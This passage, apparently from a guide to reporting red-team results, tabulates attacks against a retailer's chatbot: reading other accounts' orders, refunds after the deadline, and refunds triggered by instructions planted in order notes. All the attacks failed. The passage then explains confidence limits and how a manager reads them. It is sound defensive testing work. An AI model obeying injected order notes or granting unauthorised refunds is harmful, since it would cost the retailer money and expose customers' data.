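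| Goal | Way in | Attempts | Successes | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See another test account's order | Chat | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Get a refund after the deadline | Chat | 600 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Trigger a refund through an order note | Order note | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Each limit applies to probes drawn from the same list during that week. The statement includes no limit for the adaptive attacks, because each message depended on the replies to earlier ones and another attacker might search differently. If the retailer wants 95% confidence that all three limits hold together, the testers can allow only a 1.7% chance of error for each, which raises the limits to about 0.7%, 0.7% and 1.4%.

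The report could open with "None of 300 order-note probes triggered a refund, so we expect fewer than about 1% of such probes to work." A manager can compare that figure with the £10 cap and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The manager can also see that nobody tested the older accounts and ask an engineer to check their permissions.
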